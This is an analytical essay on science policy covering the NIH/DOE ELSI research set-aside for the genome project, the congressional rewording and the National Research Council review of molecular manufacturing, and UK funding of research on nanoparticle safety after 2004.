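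Hanna thinks the group's narrow membership limited its agenda. It concentrated on privacy, the safety of new tests and the fair use of genetic information, and gave little attention to commercial influence on the science. Commercialisation was one of the nine topics on which NIH invited proposals in 1990, but she found only one directly related grant, worth $100,000, in 1992. Several members admitted to her that they had missed the subject, and one said they had assumed other staff were handling it. A dispute with the director of NIH over patenting gene fragments then contributed to Watson's resignation. The following year, Congress wrote the 5 per cent floor into law and specified that the research should cover legal issues about patents.

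The working group did not award the grants. The budget was reserved for ethical, legal and social research, but researchers mostly proposed their own projects. At NIH, a panel of specialists scored each proposal, the institute's advisory council checked the scoring and advised on priorities, and the director decided which to fund. The Energy Department sent each proposal to three experts and gave its staff more say. Some members of the working group were investigators on funded projects, although Hanna found no evidence that they had influenced the awards.

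Without a protected budget, ELSI researchers would have competed directly with laboratory geneticists and would probably have won much less funding. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, an advisory panel that later reviewed both programmes, reported in *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI) Research Programs* (2000) that ELSI proposals had consistently scored lower than other NIH proposals. It suspected that one cause was their mixture of disciplines. A single project might involve genetics, law and anthropology, and no reviewer knew all three. NIH also assembled new reviewers for each round, so they had little chance to develop common standards.

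### What the money paid for

| Fiscal year | NIH spending on ELSI | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million | 3% |
| 1995 | $6.3 million | about 5.1% |
| 2016 | $18.9 million | at least 5% |
| 2018 | $21 million | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $21 million | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $22 million | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $23 million | 5.3% |
| 2023 | $23.5 million | at least 5% |

The figures for 1990, 1995 and 2023 come from NHGRI, and the others from Dolan and colleagues. The 1995 share is the average for 1992 to 1995. By the end of fiscal 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million in total and the Energy Department about $18.2 million.

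The yearly sum grew fifteenfold between 1990 and 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of the increase came from growth in the institute's research budget, because the share barely moved after 1992 and has in practice stayed close to the legal minimum. Watson had suggested that the share might reach 10 per cent by 1996. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly chaired the working group that year, called the split between sequencing and social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?"

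The set-aside was still large for the field. Zwart and colleagues write that it made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. Dolan and colleagues say there was almost no earlier literature to draw on in considering a new technology's social effects.

By early 1996, NIH had funded 126 projects and related activities, including 48 on bringing genetic tests into medical care, 31 on privacy and fairness, 14 on the conduct of genetic research itself and 21 on education. Researchers in Florida examined what new tests would mean for insurers. A group in Iowa worked out what to tell donors of stored tissue before scientists used it for genetics, and another in Oklahoma studied how two Native American communities made collective decisions about such research. The 5 per cent share somewhat overstates the money spent on risks, because some projects, such as a high-school genetics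 course, were useful but did little to find or prevent harm.

NIH sometimes chose the questions itself. After researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, people expected a rush of healthy couples wanting to know whether they carried it. In 1991 NIH invited proposals on how to test and counsel them, and eight institutions shared an initial $1 million. The studies found much less demand than expected, and most people tested showed no undue anxiety. These findings came after the Office of Technology Assessment had reported on carrier screening in August 1992, and Hanna thought the studies would help counsellors more than policymakers. NIH was quicker with inherited cancer, inviting studies in 1994, before anyone had isolated a breast cancer gene.

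### The evaluation that ended the working group

The working group both advised on research and developed policy, and its policy role drew criticism. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the programmes had no effective way to put recommendations to Congress or the executive branch, and called for an independent body. Thomas Murray, a member of the working group, had already warned the public to stay vigilant because a handful of scholars had no authority to decide what should be done.

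Francis Collins succeeded Watson in 1993. Early in 1996 he vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, a law professor who had chaired the group since 1995, resigned in February, accusing the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. She also said Collins had begun to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without its consent. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

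On 30 April Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the arrangement. Its eleven members included lawyers, physicians, public health specialists, a genome scientist, a sociologist of science and the president of the Institute of Medicine. Collins and Patrinos asked it to identify the functions the programme would need in future and to recommend a structure for them, but not to examine whether Collins had interfered.

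The committee kept largely to that question. In its findings, published as NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, it raised serious concerns about the group's resources and independence, and about the genome centre's staff not sharing essential information with the group. It noted "strong differences of opinion" over what staff had told the group about grants, but said there was no need to resolve them. It concluded that the group's mission was too broad for any single body. It proposed that a small committee oversee the grants, that NIH coordinate ethics across its institutes, and that a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services handle policy.

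The remaining members resigned, and the group's work ended by 1997. Dolan and colleagues offer two readings. Collins and Patrinos may have ordered the evaluation to get rid of a group that had become too independent. Or the evaluation may have moved policy work to better places, including an advisory committee on genetic testing that the health secretary chartered in 1998. Both readings may be partly right. The policy committee recommended in 1996 was created, but the advisers who remained close to the grants had a smaller role, reviewing the portfolio and suggesting priorities.

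The set-aside survived all this intact because its money depended on the statute, not on the advisers. But the planning group that reviewed the grants in 2000 listed behavioural genetics among the subjects that needed more attention, four years after Collins had stopped the anthology on it.

### How much did the programme contribute to the 2008 Act?

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of May 2008 bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) lists the Act among the programme's effects, but says only that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum" to it.

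In April 1991, the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, to cover genetic discrimination in its rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The agency adopted none of the group's recommendations in its final regulations. In March 1995, after further discussions with the group, it issued guidance extending the Act's protection to people whom employers treated unfairly because of genetic information.

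Progress on insurance took longer. In 1993 the group's task force recommended that insurers should not use genetic information to deny or limit health coverage, and that everyone should have access to basic health services. President Clinton's health reform plan drew on the task force's work but failed in Congress. In July 1995 the working group held a workshop with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a public-private partnership, and then published recommendations against genetic discrimination. Members of Congress soon introduced several bills, and according to NHGRI, the drafters of a number of them considered the recommendations. Representative Louise Slaughter's bill, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination in Health Insurance Act of 1995, had nearly the same name as the law that passed thirteen years later.

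The programme very probably helped to shape the early bills, but it is much harder to show that the law depended on it. Representative David Obey had raised discrimination by insurers and employers when Congress first debated the genome project. The Office of Technology Assessment and the insurers' trade associations were also studying the problem. The working group had also been gone for eleven of the thirteen years before the Act passed.

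The task force and the 1995 recommendations came from the working group, which the two agencies funded from their administrative budgets, separately from the 5 per cent for research grants. There is less evidence here that the grants themselves influenced policy. However, the Energy Department paid for a model Genetic Privacy Act by George Annas and colleagues at Boston University, and the planning group credited the model act with a direct impact on state legislation.

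The link between research and law is clearer for gene patents. ELSI studies informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics, and that report became part of the evidence in the case against Myriad Genetics. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. The research had a route into the case because the committee's job was to turn it into advice.

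### Studying a project from inside its budget

The most serious objection to the programme is that its researchers were funded by the project whose consequences they studied, and could not question that project's direction. According to Dolan and colleagues, bioethicists worried early on that the grants would leave them professionally indebted to the project or draw their attention "downstream" to its applications. They might then write about fair insurance without asking whether the country should be spending $3 billion on sequencing.

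Andrews reported a remark by Watson that suggests he intended something of the kind. She said he told a genetics policy meeting that he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", headed by the former child star Shirley Temple Black. Andrews had fallen out with the institute by the time she published this, and Watson may have been joking. Watson's insistence on appointing Beckwith also suggests he had no such intention.

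The grants provide better evidence than the anecdotes. NIH funded one study of how the project's research agenda was set, so the subject was not forbidden. But Hanna found no evidence that the working group had ever directly addressed the project's effect on science. The planning group found few legal, historical or philosophical studies in 2000, and blamed this partly on NIH's long application form, which suited clinical and survey researchers. Dolan and colleagues suspect that projects without a use in medicine struggle to get funding, and that there may be gaps in areas critical of genome science. They do not present this as a finding, because nobody had recently reviewed the portfolio to check.

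Other critics think ELSI researchers speculate about technologies that don't yet exist, exaggerate the dangers, and provoke a backlash against promising research. Fabi and Goldberg, whom Dolan and colleagues cite, argue that concentrating bioethics money on genomics and other emerging technologies disproportionately harms people of colour, whose most pressing health problems may lie elsewhere. Because the set-aside is reserved for genomics, other subjects can't compete for that money, even if they might deserve it more.

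Eric Juengst, who directed the NIH programme in its early years, has defended the design by calling it an "un-commission". A commission has a few appointed members, covers the subjects they choose, and then closes. The ELSI programme lets any American scholar propose a question, selects proposals by competition, and continues for as long as the science does. Critics reply that only people who can write a grant application can propose questions, which leaves out most of the public.

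The record of commissions supports Juengst's case. In 1985 Congress created a biomedical ethics board, with a 14-member advisory committee that would have put genetics at the top of its agenda. The committee collapsed in a dispute over abortion before issuing a report. Grants to scattered academics are less vulnerable to this kind of collapse, because the recipients don't have to agree.

Defenders inside NIH have generally accepted part of the objection about independence. The 1996 evaluators thought a "totally independent critique" of federal research might be impossible within the federal government, but wanted to keep the grants inside the genome project so that ELSI researchers would stay in touch with the science. Jean McEwen and colleagues, writing from NHGRI in 2014, called the programme an experiment and likewise treated its researchers' independence as a continuing challenge. Dolan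 and colleagues accept the grants but want agencies outside NIH to make the policy. That seems the most sensible division, though it works only if those agencies exist and read the research.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Other funders have copied the design. In 2001 the Dutch government set aside 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget for social and ethical research, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have allocated 2 to 5 per cent. *From reading to writing genomes*, a 2025 article, describes ELSI as a template for funders in the United States and abroad, and also considers what happens when scientists build chromosomes instead of reading them.

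The Energy Department eventually closed its own programme, perhaps partly because the 1993 law did not apply to it. The end of the genome project in 2003 presumably mattered too.

The law still sets a minimum for the NIH programme's spending. In fiscal 2023, the last year in NHGRI's published series, the programme spent $23.53 million. Of that, 71 per cent went to researchers' own proposals, including training grants, and most of the rest went to activities that NHGRI had initiated, such as research centres and a website for the field. The sums for 2025 and 2026 depend on NHGRI's budget for outside research. If that budget has stayed near its 2021 level of $437 million, the minimum is about $22 million a year. A budget cut would lower the minimum, even if new uses of genetic information were multiplying.

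## Molecular manufacturing: a study whose question Congress changed

Congress used its 1993 law on the genome project to protect a research budget. Its 2003 law on nanotechnology, the control of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, specified the questions for an expert review. An early version would have had reviewers assess whether one ambitious and frightening kind of nanotechnology was possible, but the final version had them assess something chemists could already do.

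### Drexler's machines and Smalley's objections

The ambitious kind of nanotechnology was molecular manufacturing. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in a 1981 paper, popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Most factories cut, grind or etch material into shape, but Drexler's machines would build things up from molecules. A machine would hold a reactive molecule on a handle, move it into position, let it bond there, and fetch the next. The positioning would be precise to about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, already do something similar when they link amino acids into chains. Drexler's machines would use a wider range of building blocks and place them in three dimensions.

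According to a later review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Drexler projected in *Nanosystems* that molecular manufacturing equipment could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and double its own stock in the same time. At that rate, one factory could become 256 within a day, given enough raw material.

Drexler had warned of the dangers for years. In the best-known scenario, "grey goo", tiny self-replicating machines outcompete living things and consume the earth's resources to make more of themselves. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, think such machines are physically possible, but Drexler says nobody could make them by accident. Both men consider other risks more likely and more urgent. Small factories that copy themselves would let a state, or perhaps a terrorist group,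 design new weapons quickly and mass-produce them cheaply. Phoenix also feared an arms race, or a country using force to keep a rival from getting the technology.

By 2003 these fears had reached a wide public. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured swarms of nanoscale robots that kill people. In April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the subject, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). In its briefing, the committee described both works and added that many experts dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction. The four witnesses included Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the kind of nanotechnology Drexler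 had in mind.

The most prominent scientific critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that because several atoms take part in a chemical reaction at once, a machine that controlled each of them would need more "fingers" than the space could hold. The fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would also stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms, and that his tools would bring reactive molecules together much as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water could not produce materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler responded that his reactions would need no water, because machinery would guide the molecules.

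*Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society that sympathised with Drexler, thought the two men were talking past each other. None of the experts Open Philanthropy later consulted suggested that the debate had settled anything.

### The change of wording

*Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) quotes the clause that Congress deleted. It would have ordered a "study on molecular manufacturing" to develop, as far as possible, a consensus on whether the technology was feasible, together with a timeframe and a research agenda. The act that became law in December 2003 instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules settle into an ordered structure by themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice crystals.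 Manufacturers already used it to make membranes and medical sensors, so its feasibility was clear before the study began.

According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the field's trade body, admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the charge as "an elaborate fantasy" about a devious cabal. The New Atlantis suggested that the Alliance did not want the public to associate its members, who worked on products such as semiconductors, sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers, with Drexler's vision.

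The Alliance official's admission is decent evidence that the group asked for the change, since the official had no obvious reason to invent the story, but it is weaker evidence that the request caused the change. Adam Keiper, then managing editor of The New Atlantis, credits the original report to the owner of the blog that published his article, so the two accounts rest on the same admission. Neither account quotes McCain's staff, who may have acted on the Alliance's request or may have shared the doubts that many scientists already had about Drexler.

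The New Atlantis also argued that legislators were funding Drexler's vision while refusing to examine it. In the House debate, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas had spoken of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". If that was why Congress was voting to spend so much, it had a strong reason to find out whether self-replication was possible.

### Three assignments for one committee

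The act assigned the study to the National Research Council, which ran the National Academies' studies at the time. The council's *Statement of Task* reproduces the legal text, which has three parts.

The first was a review, to be repeated every three years, of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal agencies' research in the field. Congress listed 13 items for the review to cover. Lawmakers asked for assessments of the initiative's technical accomplishments, its management, each agency's funding, the transfer of technology to companies, interdisciplinary work, and attention to ethical, legal and environmental concerns. They also asked for a review of the coordinating office, analyses of America's international position in nanotechnology and the technology's effect on the economy, and advice on goals, research areas, budgets and measures of success.

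The second part was the one-time study of self-assembly. The third was a one-time study of "responsible development", meaning whether the field needed standards, guidelines or strategies. Congress named six subjects that this study had to include:

- nanoscale machines that copy themselves
- what happens if those machines get into the natural environment
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- using nanotechnology to make people more intelligent
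- using nanotechnology to develop AI

Congress had dropped the question of whether machines like Drexler's could work, but it still wanted to know whether self-replicating machines needed rules. The second question is hard to answer without some view on the first.

### The committee takes up the deleted question

The National Research Council published the results in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The National Science Foundation, itself a large funder of nanotechnology, paid for the study. James Williams, a materials scientist at Ohio State University, chaired the 23-member committee, and the physicist Cherry Murray of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was vice chair. Many of the other members came from industry, including IBM, L-3 Communications and a robotics company. One came from the Union of Concerned Scientists and another from a Californian church. Neither Drexler nor Smalley was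 a member, but Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize for private spaceflight and an adviser to the Foresight Institute, was. The draft's 12 reviewers included George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist whose opinion a British review had cited when it dismissed molecular manufacturing in 2004.

At a public workshop in February 2005, two government officials, one of them the director of the initiative's coordinating office, urged the committee to keep to a few subjects directly relevant to the initiative. Keiper, who was there, reports that members refused. Alan Goldstein of Alfred University said that if they did not look into molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!" On the second day the committee was due to hear from the NanoBusiness Alliance, the Foresight Institute and Drexler.

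The committee then decided to consider, in addition to the question in the statute, whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision. A statement of task usually limits what a panel studies, but this panel avoided most of that limit by interpreting its task broadly. The deletion of the original clause still mattered because that clause had required a timeframe and a research agenda. The committee no longer had to supply either one, and its report included neither.

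### "Cannot be reliably predicted"

The committee dealt quickly with the official question. It found that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and simple devices but unlikely to produce complex objects in quantity, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. The chance of a fault rises with the number of parts. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product with a thousand parts would have a fault about once in every thousand copies. A product with ten million parts would have ten faults on average, and only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect. Living cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting and purifying parts and limiting how they can move, so complex products need something more than self-assembly.

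The National Research Council committee that studied molecular manufacturing found some evidence that people could control individual atoms. Researchers had used a scanning probe, a microscope with an atomically sharp tip, to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at that scale. Chip factories were then working at 90 nanometres, and if they kept halving that size every five years or so, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. But the laboratory experiments were slow and very difficult, and most of them involved flat surfaces.

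To make large objects, Drexler's machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. He had published calculations indicating that they could achieve all three. The committee accepted that these calculations drew on established science, but said it struggled to judge them because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, which turned out to be right, and to modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

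The study recommended experiments to settle the matter. It recommended that scientists identify directions biochemists were not already pursuing, define a few basic steps critical to the long-term goal, and outline proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in themselves. It also recommended that funders back investigators who could produce demonstrations linked to the abstract models.

### How much space the named risks got

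The committee treated the third assignment more narrowly than the second. Its chapter on responsible development focuses on whether engineered nanoparticles are toxic, and on regulation, standards and public involvement. Its main text does not assess any of the six subjects Congress had named. Those subjects came up mostly at a workshop in March 2005, which the National Research Council summarised in an appendix.

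| Subject named in the act | Treatment in the 2006 report |
|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | No assessment; two workshop speakers on public opinion mentioned them in passing |
| Release of such machines | No assessment |
| Encryption | No assessment and no workshop talk |
| Defensive technologies | One workshop talk, by an ethicist |
| Enhancing human intelligence | One workshop talk, by an ethicist |
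| Developing AI | Preface sets it aside as premature; no workshop talk |

In the talk on defence, Rosalyn Berne of the University of Virginia said that between 26 and 32 per cent of the initiative's money went to military ends. Surveys presented at the same workshop suggest that the public might have welcomed more on defence. The 706 respondents to a 2004 survey worried most about privacy and least about self-replicating robots, and an arms race was among their other concerns. Participants in separate discussion groups named military uses, including an arms race and terrorism, as the most important downside.

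The committee explained in the preface that it had discussed the "more futuristic aspects" of nanotechnology, such as its use in developing AI, and decided that assessing them would be "premature and speculative at best". It said it would address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks".

There is a good case for that decision. Congress had asked about standards and guidelines, and nobody can write a useful safety standard for a machine that has no working parts. Evidence was emerging that some nanomaterials harmed laboratory animals, and workers were already handling those materials. The committee also had many other duties and did not complete them all. For example, it declined to judge whether each agency had enough money for its goals, partly because agencies did not track their nanotechnology spending consistently.

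The phrase "perceived risks" goes beyond what the committee had shown. Its chapter on self-assembly had concluded that nobody could predict what these manufacturing systems would be able to do. If that was right, nobody could say that the dangers were merely perceived. The committee would have been more consistent if it had reported that the risks depended on an open question and listed the experimental results that should prompt a government to look again. It did consider the subject and give a reason, which is better than overlooking it, but the reason takes up only a sentence or two and has no supporting argument.

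### Why the experiments got little money

Open Philanthropy reads the 2006 findings as inconclusive, noting that the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future factories could do. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about whether the technology was feasible, and how to achieve it, had stalled progress. On his view, an inconclusive review leaves this main obstacle in place, and the committee's experiments would have been the way to remove it.

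Drexler's critics think his idea deserved its low priority. A 2004 British review by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. Open Philanthropy was unsure that this criticism applied to Drexler's more careful proposals, because it seemed aimed at his earlier, looser ones. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, argued that ordinary nanoscience was already directly relevant to the proposals in *Nanosystems*, and that progress was slow mainly because the science was hard. An anonymous commenter on Keiper's article pointed out that nobody had demonstrated a single basic step with the molecular tools Drexler described. Phoenix had told the committee that molecular manufacturing deserved the same respect as quantum computing,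 but by 2005 researchers had at least run simple quantum algorithms.

The call for experiments did not lead to funding. It named no agency or sum, and it was not among the six formal recommendations in the National Research Council summary, one of which was to expand research on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology. The way funders chose projects was also a problem. Ari Requicha, who worked on molecular robotics at the University of Southern California, had told the committee that the initiative's review panels were "extremely conservative", and that people with risky ideas had to go to the Pentagon's research agency instead.

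The 2015 federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the initiative. Open Philanthropy found that nobody was making a focused effort toward molecular manufacturing, although some research with other goals was relevant. It had also heard that academics working on the ethics of nanotechnology did little on the subject. Private money was scarce too, with the Foresight Institute taking in about $814,000 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing $2,194. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field.

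The change of wording is probably not to blame for this. The committee examined the deleted question anyway and could not answer it, and a committee with the original instructions would have faced the same lack of experiments. The original clause might still have helped, because agencies would have found it harder to ignore a research agenda that Congress had explicitly ordered than advice at the end of a chapter.

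### The risk as it looked a decade later

Open Philanthropy's own brief review, which it called a "shallow investigation", rested mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and one of the organisation's scientific advisers. They generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might arrive within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer.

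Open Philanthropy concluded that molecular manufacturing did not yet pose a significant risk. The people it consulted thought the technology was very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely unless a government developed it in secret, and they disagreed about how plausible that was. The reviewers' main concern, if the technology did arrive, was weapons, such as new kinds of drones and cheap centrifuges for enriching uranium. They were highly uncertain whether grey goo was possible or whether anyone would want to make it.

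They were also unsure whether a philanthropist should pay for the missing experiments. Research into whether molecular manufacturing works would help governments judge the danger, but it would also bring the technology closer. Research aimed purely at safety would avoid that problem, but Drexler knew of no technical agenda for it. His one suggestion was to design factories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

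## UK nanotechnology: a commissioned review and the money that followed

The two British academies that found no evidence for Drexler's machines in 2004 were much more worried about the tiny particles that companies were already putting into products. They listed the missing research and estimated its annual cost. The government agreed to an independent check on its progress after two years, so readers can compare what the experts asked for with what the government spent.

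### The 2004 review

In 2003 the government commissioned the review from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The academies restated their remit in a later submission, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006). They were to define the field, summarise the science, identify present uses and estimate when the most far-reaching uses might arrive. They were also to identify any implications or uncertainties for health, safety, the environment, ethics and society, and say where new regulation might be needed. The remit therefore included possible harms from the start, whereas the American committee on molecular manufacturing had to stretch its task to cover them.

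Ann Dowling of the University of Cambridge chaired the working group. Its members included Anthony Seaton, from the department of environmental and occupational medicine at Aberdeen, and Roland Clift, from a centre for environmental strategy at Surrey. So people who knew how workplaces and pollution cause illness helped write this review, whereas infection experts joined the recombinant DNA debate only after Asilomar.

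The academies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004. On its web page for the report, the Royal Society described nanoparticles as one small area of the field, but one that needed research immediately. Many uses of nanotechnology seemed to pose no new risk. A tennis racket strengthened with carbon nanotubes, for example, holds the tubes in place. The academies worried about free particles and tubes, which people might breathe in or factories might wash into rivers.

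They gave two reasons for expecting free nanoparticles to be more toxic, weight for weight, than larger pieces of the same chemical. Smaller particles have more surface for their mass, so more of the material can react. If a manufacturer makes round particles 100 times narrower, each gram has 100 times the surface. Smaller particles can probably also enter cells more easily. Studies of air pollution and mineral dusts supported this expectation. But they were mostly inferring from similar materials, because there were almost no data on what manufactured nanoparticles did in the environment.

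The academies recommended a research centre, probably made up of several existing institutions. Its scientists would study how toxic nanoparticles were, how long they lasted, whether they built up in living things, and how people and wildlife came into contact with them. They would also develop instruments to detect the particles, advise regulators, and use some of their money to fund outside groups on subjects they could not cover. The academies estimated the cost at £5–6 million a year for ten years.

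They wanted a dedicated centre because they did not think responsive-mode funding would produce this research. They did recommend such funding for working out how to measure a product's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal. They also expected that once the centre had trained enough people, those people could compete for ordinary grants.

### Priorities without a budget

The government replied in February 2005. It accepted that the research was necessary, promised "an immediate programme", and said it expected substantial progress by the two-year check. But it rejected the centre and said it would rely mainly on responsive-mode grants from the research councils, the public bodies that fund British academic science, and set up a Nanotechnology Research Coordination Group.

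Critics immediately raised concerns about funding. Robert May, then president of the Royal Society, warned that Britain should not squander its lead by failing to pay for the research, according to BioEd Online's *Britain baulks funding safety research*. In Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that the new group could tell the research councils to set money aside.

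Jones was right. The group brought together officials from departments, agencies and research councils, and in late 2005 it published 19 research objectives. The academies called its priorities sound, but each member organisation kept its own budget and its own view of what that budget should fund.

If the group had ranked the effect of inhaled nanotubes on the lungs as its most urgent question, it could not have required anyone to fund the research. Defra, the environment department, had £250,000 for nanotechnology in 2006–07, and lung health was not its main responsibility. The Department of Health considered the toxicology of nanoparticles outside its usual work and had not funded any research programmes on them by early 2007. A research council would fund the work only if a scientist applied for a grant and won it. Scientists also had to know that the question was a priority, but two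 professional societies, for chemists and physicists, reported that researchers were largely unaware of the group's progress.

In 2006 the group set up five task forces to pursue the objectives. The academies complained that most task force members were officials, and asked for more independent scientists and social scientists. The government later added members from universities and industry. That may have improved the advice, but it did not give the group any money.

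### The 2007 audit

The government asked the Council for Science and Technology, its most senior advisory body on science policy, to check its progress. John Beringer, a former pro-vice-chancellor of the University of Bristol, led a subgroup of eight. Five were council members, and the academies nominated two of the other three, Ken Donaldson and Mark Welland. The academies therefore had some influence over a judgement on how the government had treated their advice. But the spending figures came largely from the government, so it is hard to dismiss them as the academies arguing their own case.

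The Council for Science and Technology reported in *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (March 2007) that the government had allocated about £13 million over five years to the risks of manufactured nanomaterials and their social and economic implications. Nearly £10 million of this went on nanometrology, or measurement at the nanoscale, mostly through grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. About £3 million was left for toxicology, health and the environment.

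That is £0.6 million a year, about a tenth of the £5–6 million the academies had recommended. The same research council was awarding about £40 million a year in responsive-mode grants for nanotechnology, roughly 67 times what the whole government spent on studying whether the materials did harm. The trade department had also committed £90 million over six years to commercialising the technology and reserved none of it for safety. The council pointed out that the government could fund the recommended amount by modestly rebalancing its existing spending. Total government spending on nanotechnology in 2004 was about £90 million, so £5–6 million would have been around 6 per cent, slightly more than the minimum share that the US Congress had reserved for ethical, legal and social research on the genome.

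The £0.6 million average can't show whether spending rose after the government made its promise, because about three of the five years came before the promise. But the recent awards the council listed were small. They included £500,000 in September 2006 for studies of environmental effects and £750,000 from the Natural Environment Research Council for work on how the particles behave in the environment and affect wildlife.

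Britain could also use more research than it funded. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, and its laboratory had put £643,000 into two European projects with a combined budget of £35.3 million, and every participating country shared the findings. The council praised this, but argued that a country with little research of its own would soon have little to contribute.

The shortage of research affected regulation too. The government's precautionary policy was for companies to limit exposure while scientists found out more, and the council thought only a substantial research programme could justify this. The academies had noted that, under existing law, regulators could not ban the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm. Without studies, they were unlikely to get that evidence. Meanwhile, Thomas Swan, a chemicals company in County Durham, was storing its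 nanotube waste securely until someone could tell it how to dispose of it. People in government-funded public discussions believed the government was already paying for research into the risks.

### Why competitive grants did not fill the gap

The council mainly blamed the government's reliance on responsive-mode funding. It argued that basic toxicology is vital but may not be innovative enough to win a grant, and that the research councils would "rightly" turn such work down. It blamed ministers, not the reviewers, for making public safety depend on a competition with a different purpose.

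Even if some toxicology proposals won funding, they might not form a programme. Reviewers assess each application individually, so nobody checks whether the funded projects together cover the main materials or use comparable methods. A safety research centre that gave evidence to the council doubted that a "piece-meal" approach could produce a strategic programme.

Measurement research succeeded under the same system, which fits the council's argument. Measuring objects a few billionths of a metre across is a hard physics problem, and industry wants the results, so researchers could win grants for it without anyone reserving money for safety.

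Another possible explanation is that Britain had too few toxicologists to make good proposals. The government later said that this community was small, and the Natural Environment Research Council and its partners found very few environmental researchers working on manufactured nanoparticles. The council did not say how many toxicology proposals reviewers had rejected, so it is hard to tell how many failed and how many were never written. But a shortage of researchers is also a reason for directed funding, because scientists are unlikely to move into a field where they don't expect to win grants.

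The council also doubted that ordinary departmental budgets would solve the problem. Defra had exempted its nanotechnology work from a freeze on research spending, but the budget for that work was still tiny. The council suggested that the government fund a strategic programme directly, give the coordination group power to award money, or set aside part of its spending on industry support for toxicology. The last option would also have ensured that scientists tested materials companies were about to sell.

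The council's remit limited what it could recommend. The government had asked whether it had kept its commitments, how promptly and how well, and whether new developments raised issues it had not considered. The council was not to discuss wider arguments about using nanotechnology in society, or whether the commitments had been right, unless compelling new evidence appeared. It could therefore say the government had failed to deliver a research programme, but it was poorly placed to say the government should have built the centre. The council did not recommend the centre, although the academies had argued for it again in their evidence.

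The council stretched its remit in places. It endorsed the £5–6 million a year, which the government had never promised, and it considered and rejected a moratorium. It also found that no developments since 2005 raised new issues. That finding concerned the science and did not reopen the question of what nanotechnology was for or who should benefit from it.

### What the government spent next

The academies responded within days. In the Royal Society's *Initial response to CST's review of Government's progress on nanotechnologies* (2007), they urged the government to announce money earmarked for safety research.

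The government did not do so. In December 2007 it gave its main response on research in Defra's *Characterising the Potential Risks posed by Engineered Nanoparticles*. It refused to create a single funding body and left responsibility with each department, agency and research council. Future sums for nanotechnology would depend on that year's spending review. The government later chose differently for AI safety, where its own institute awards grants.

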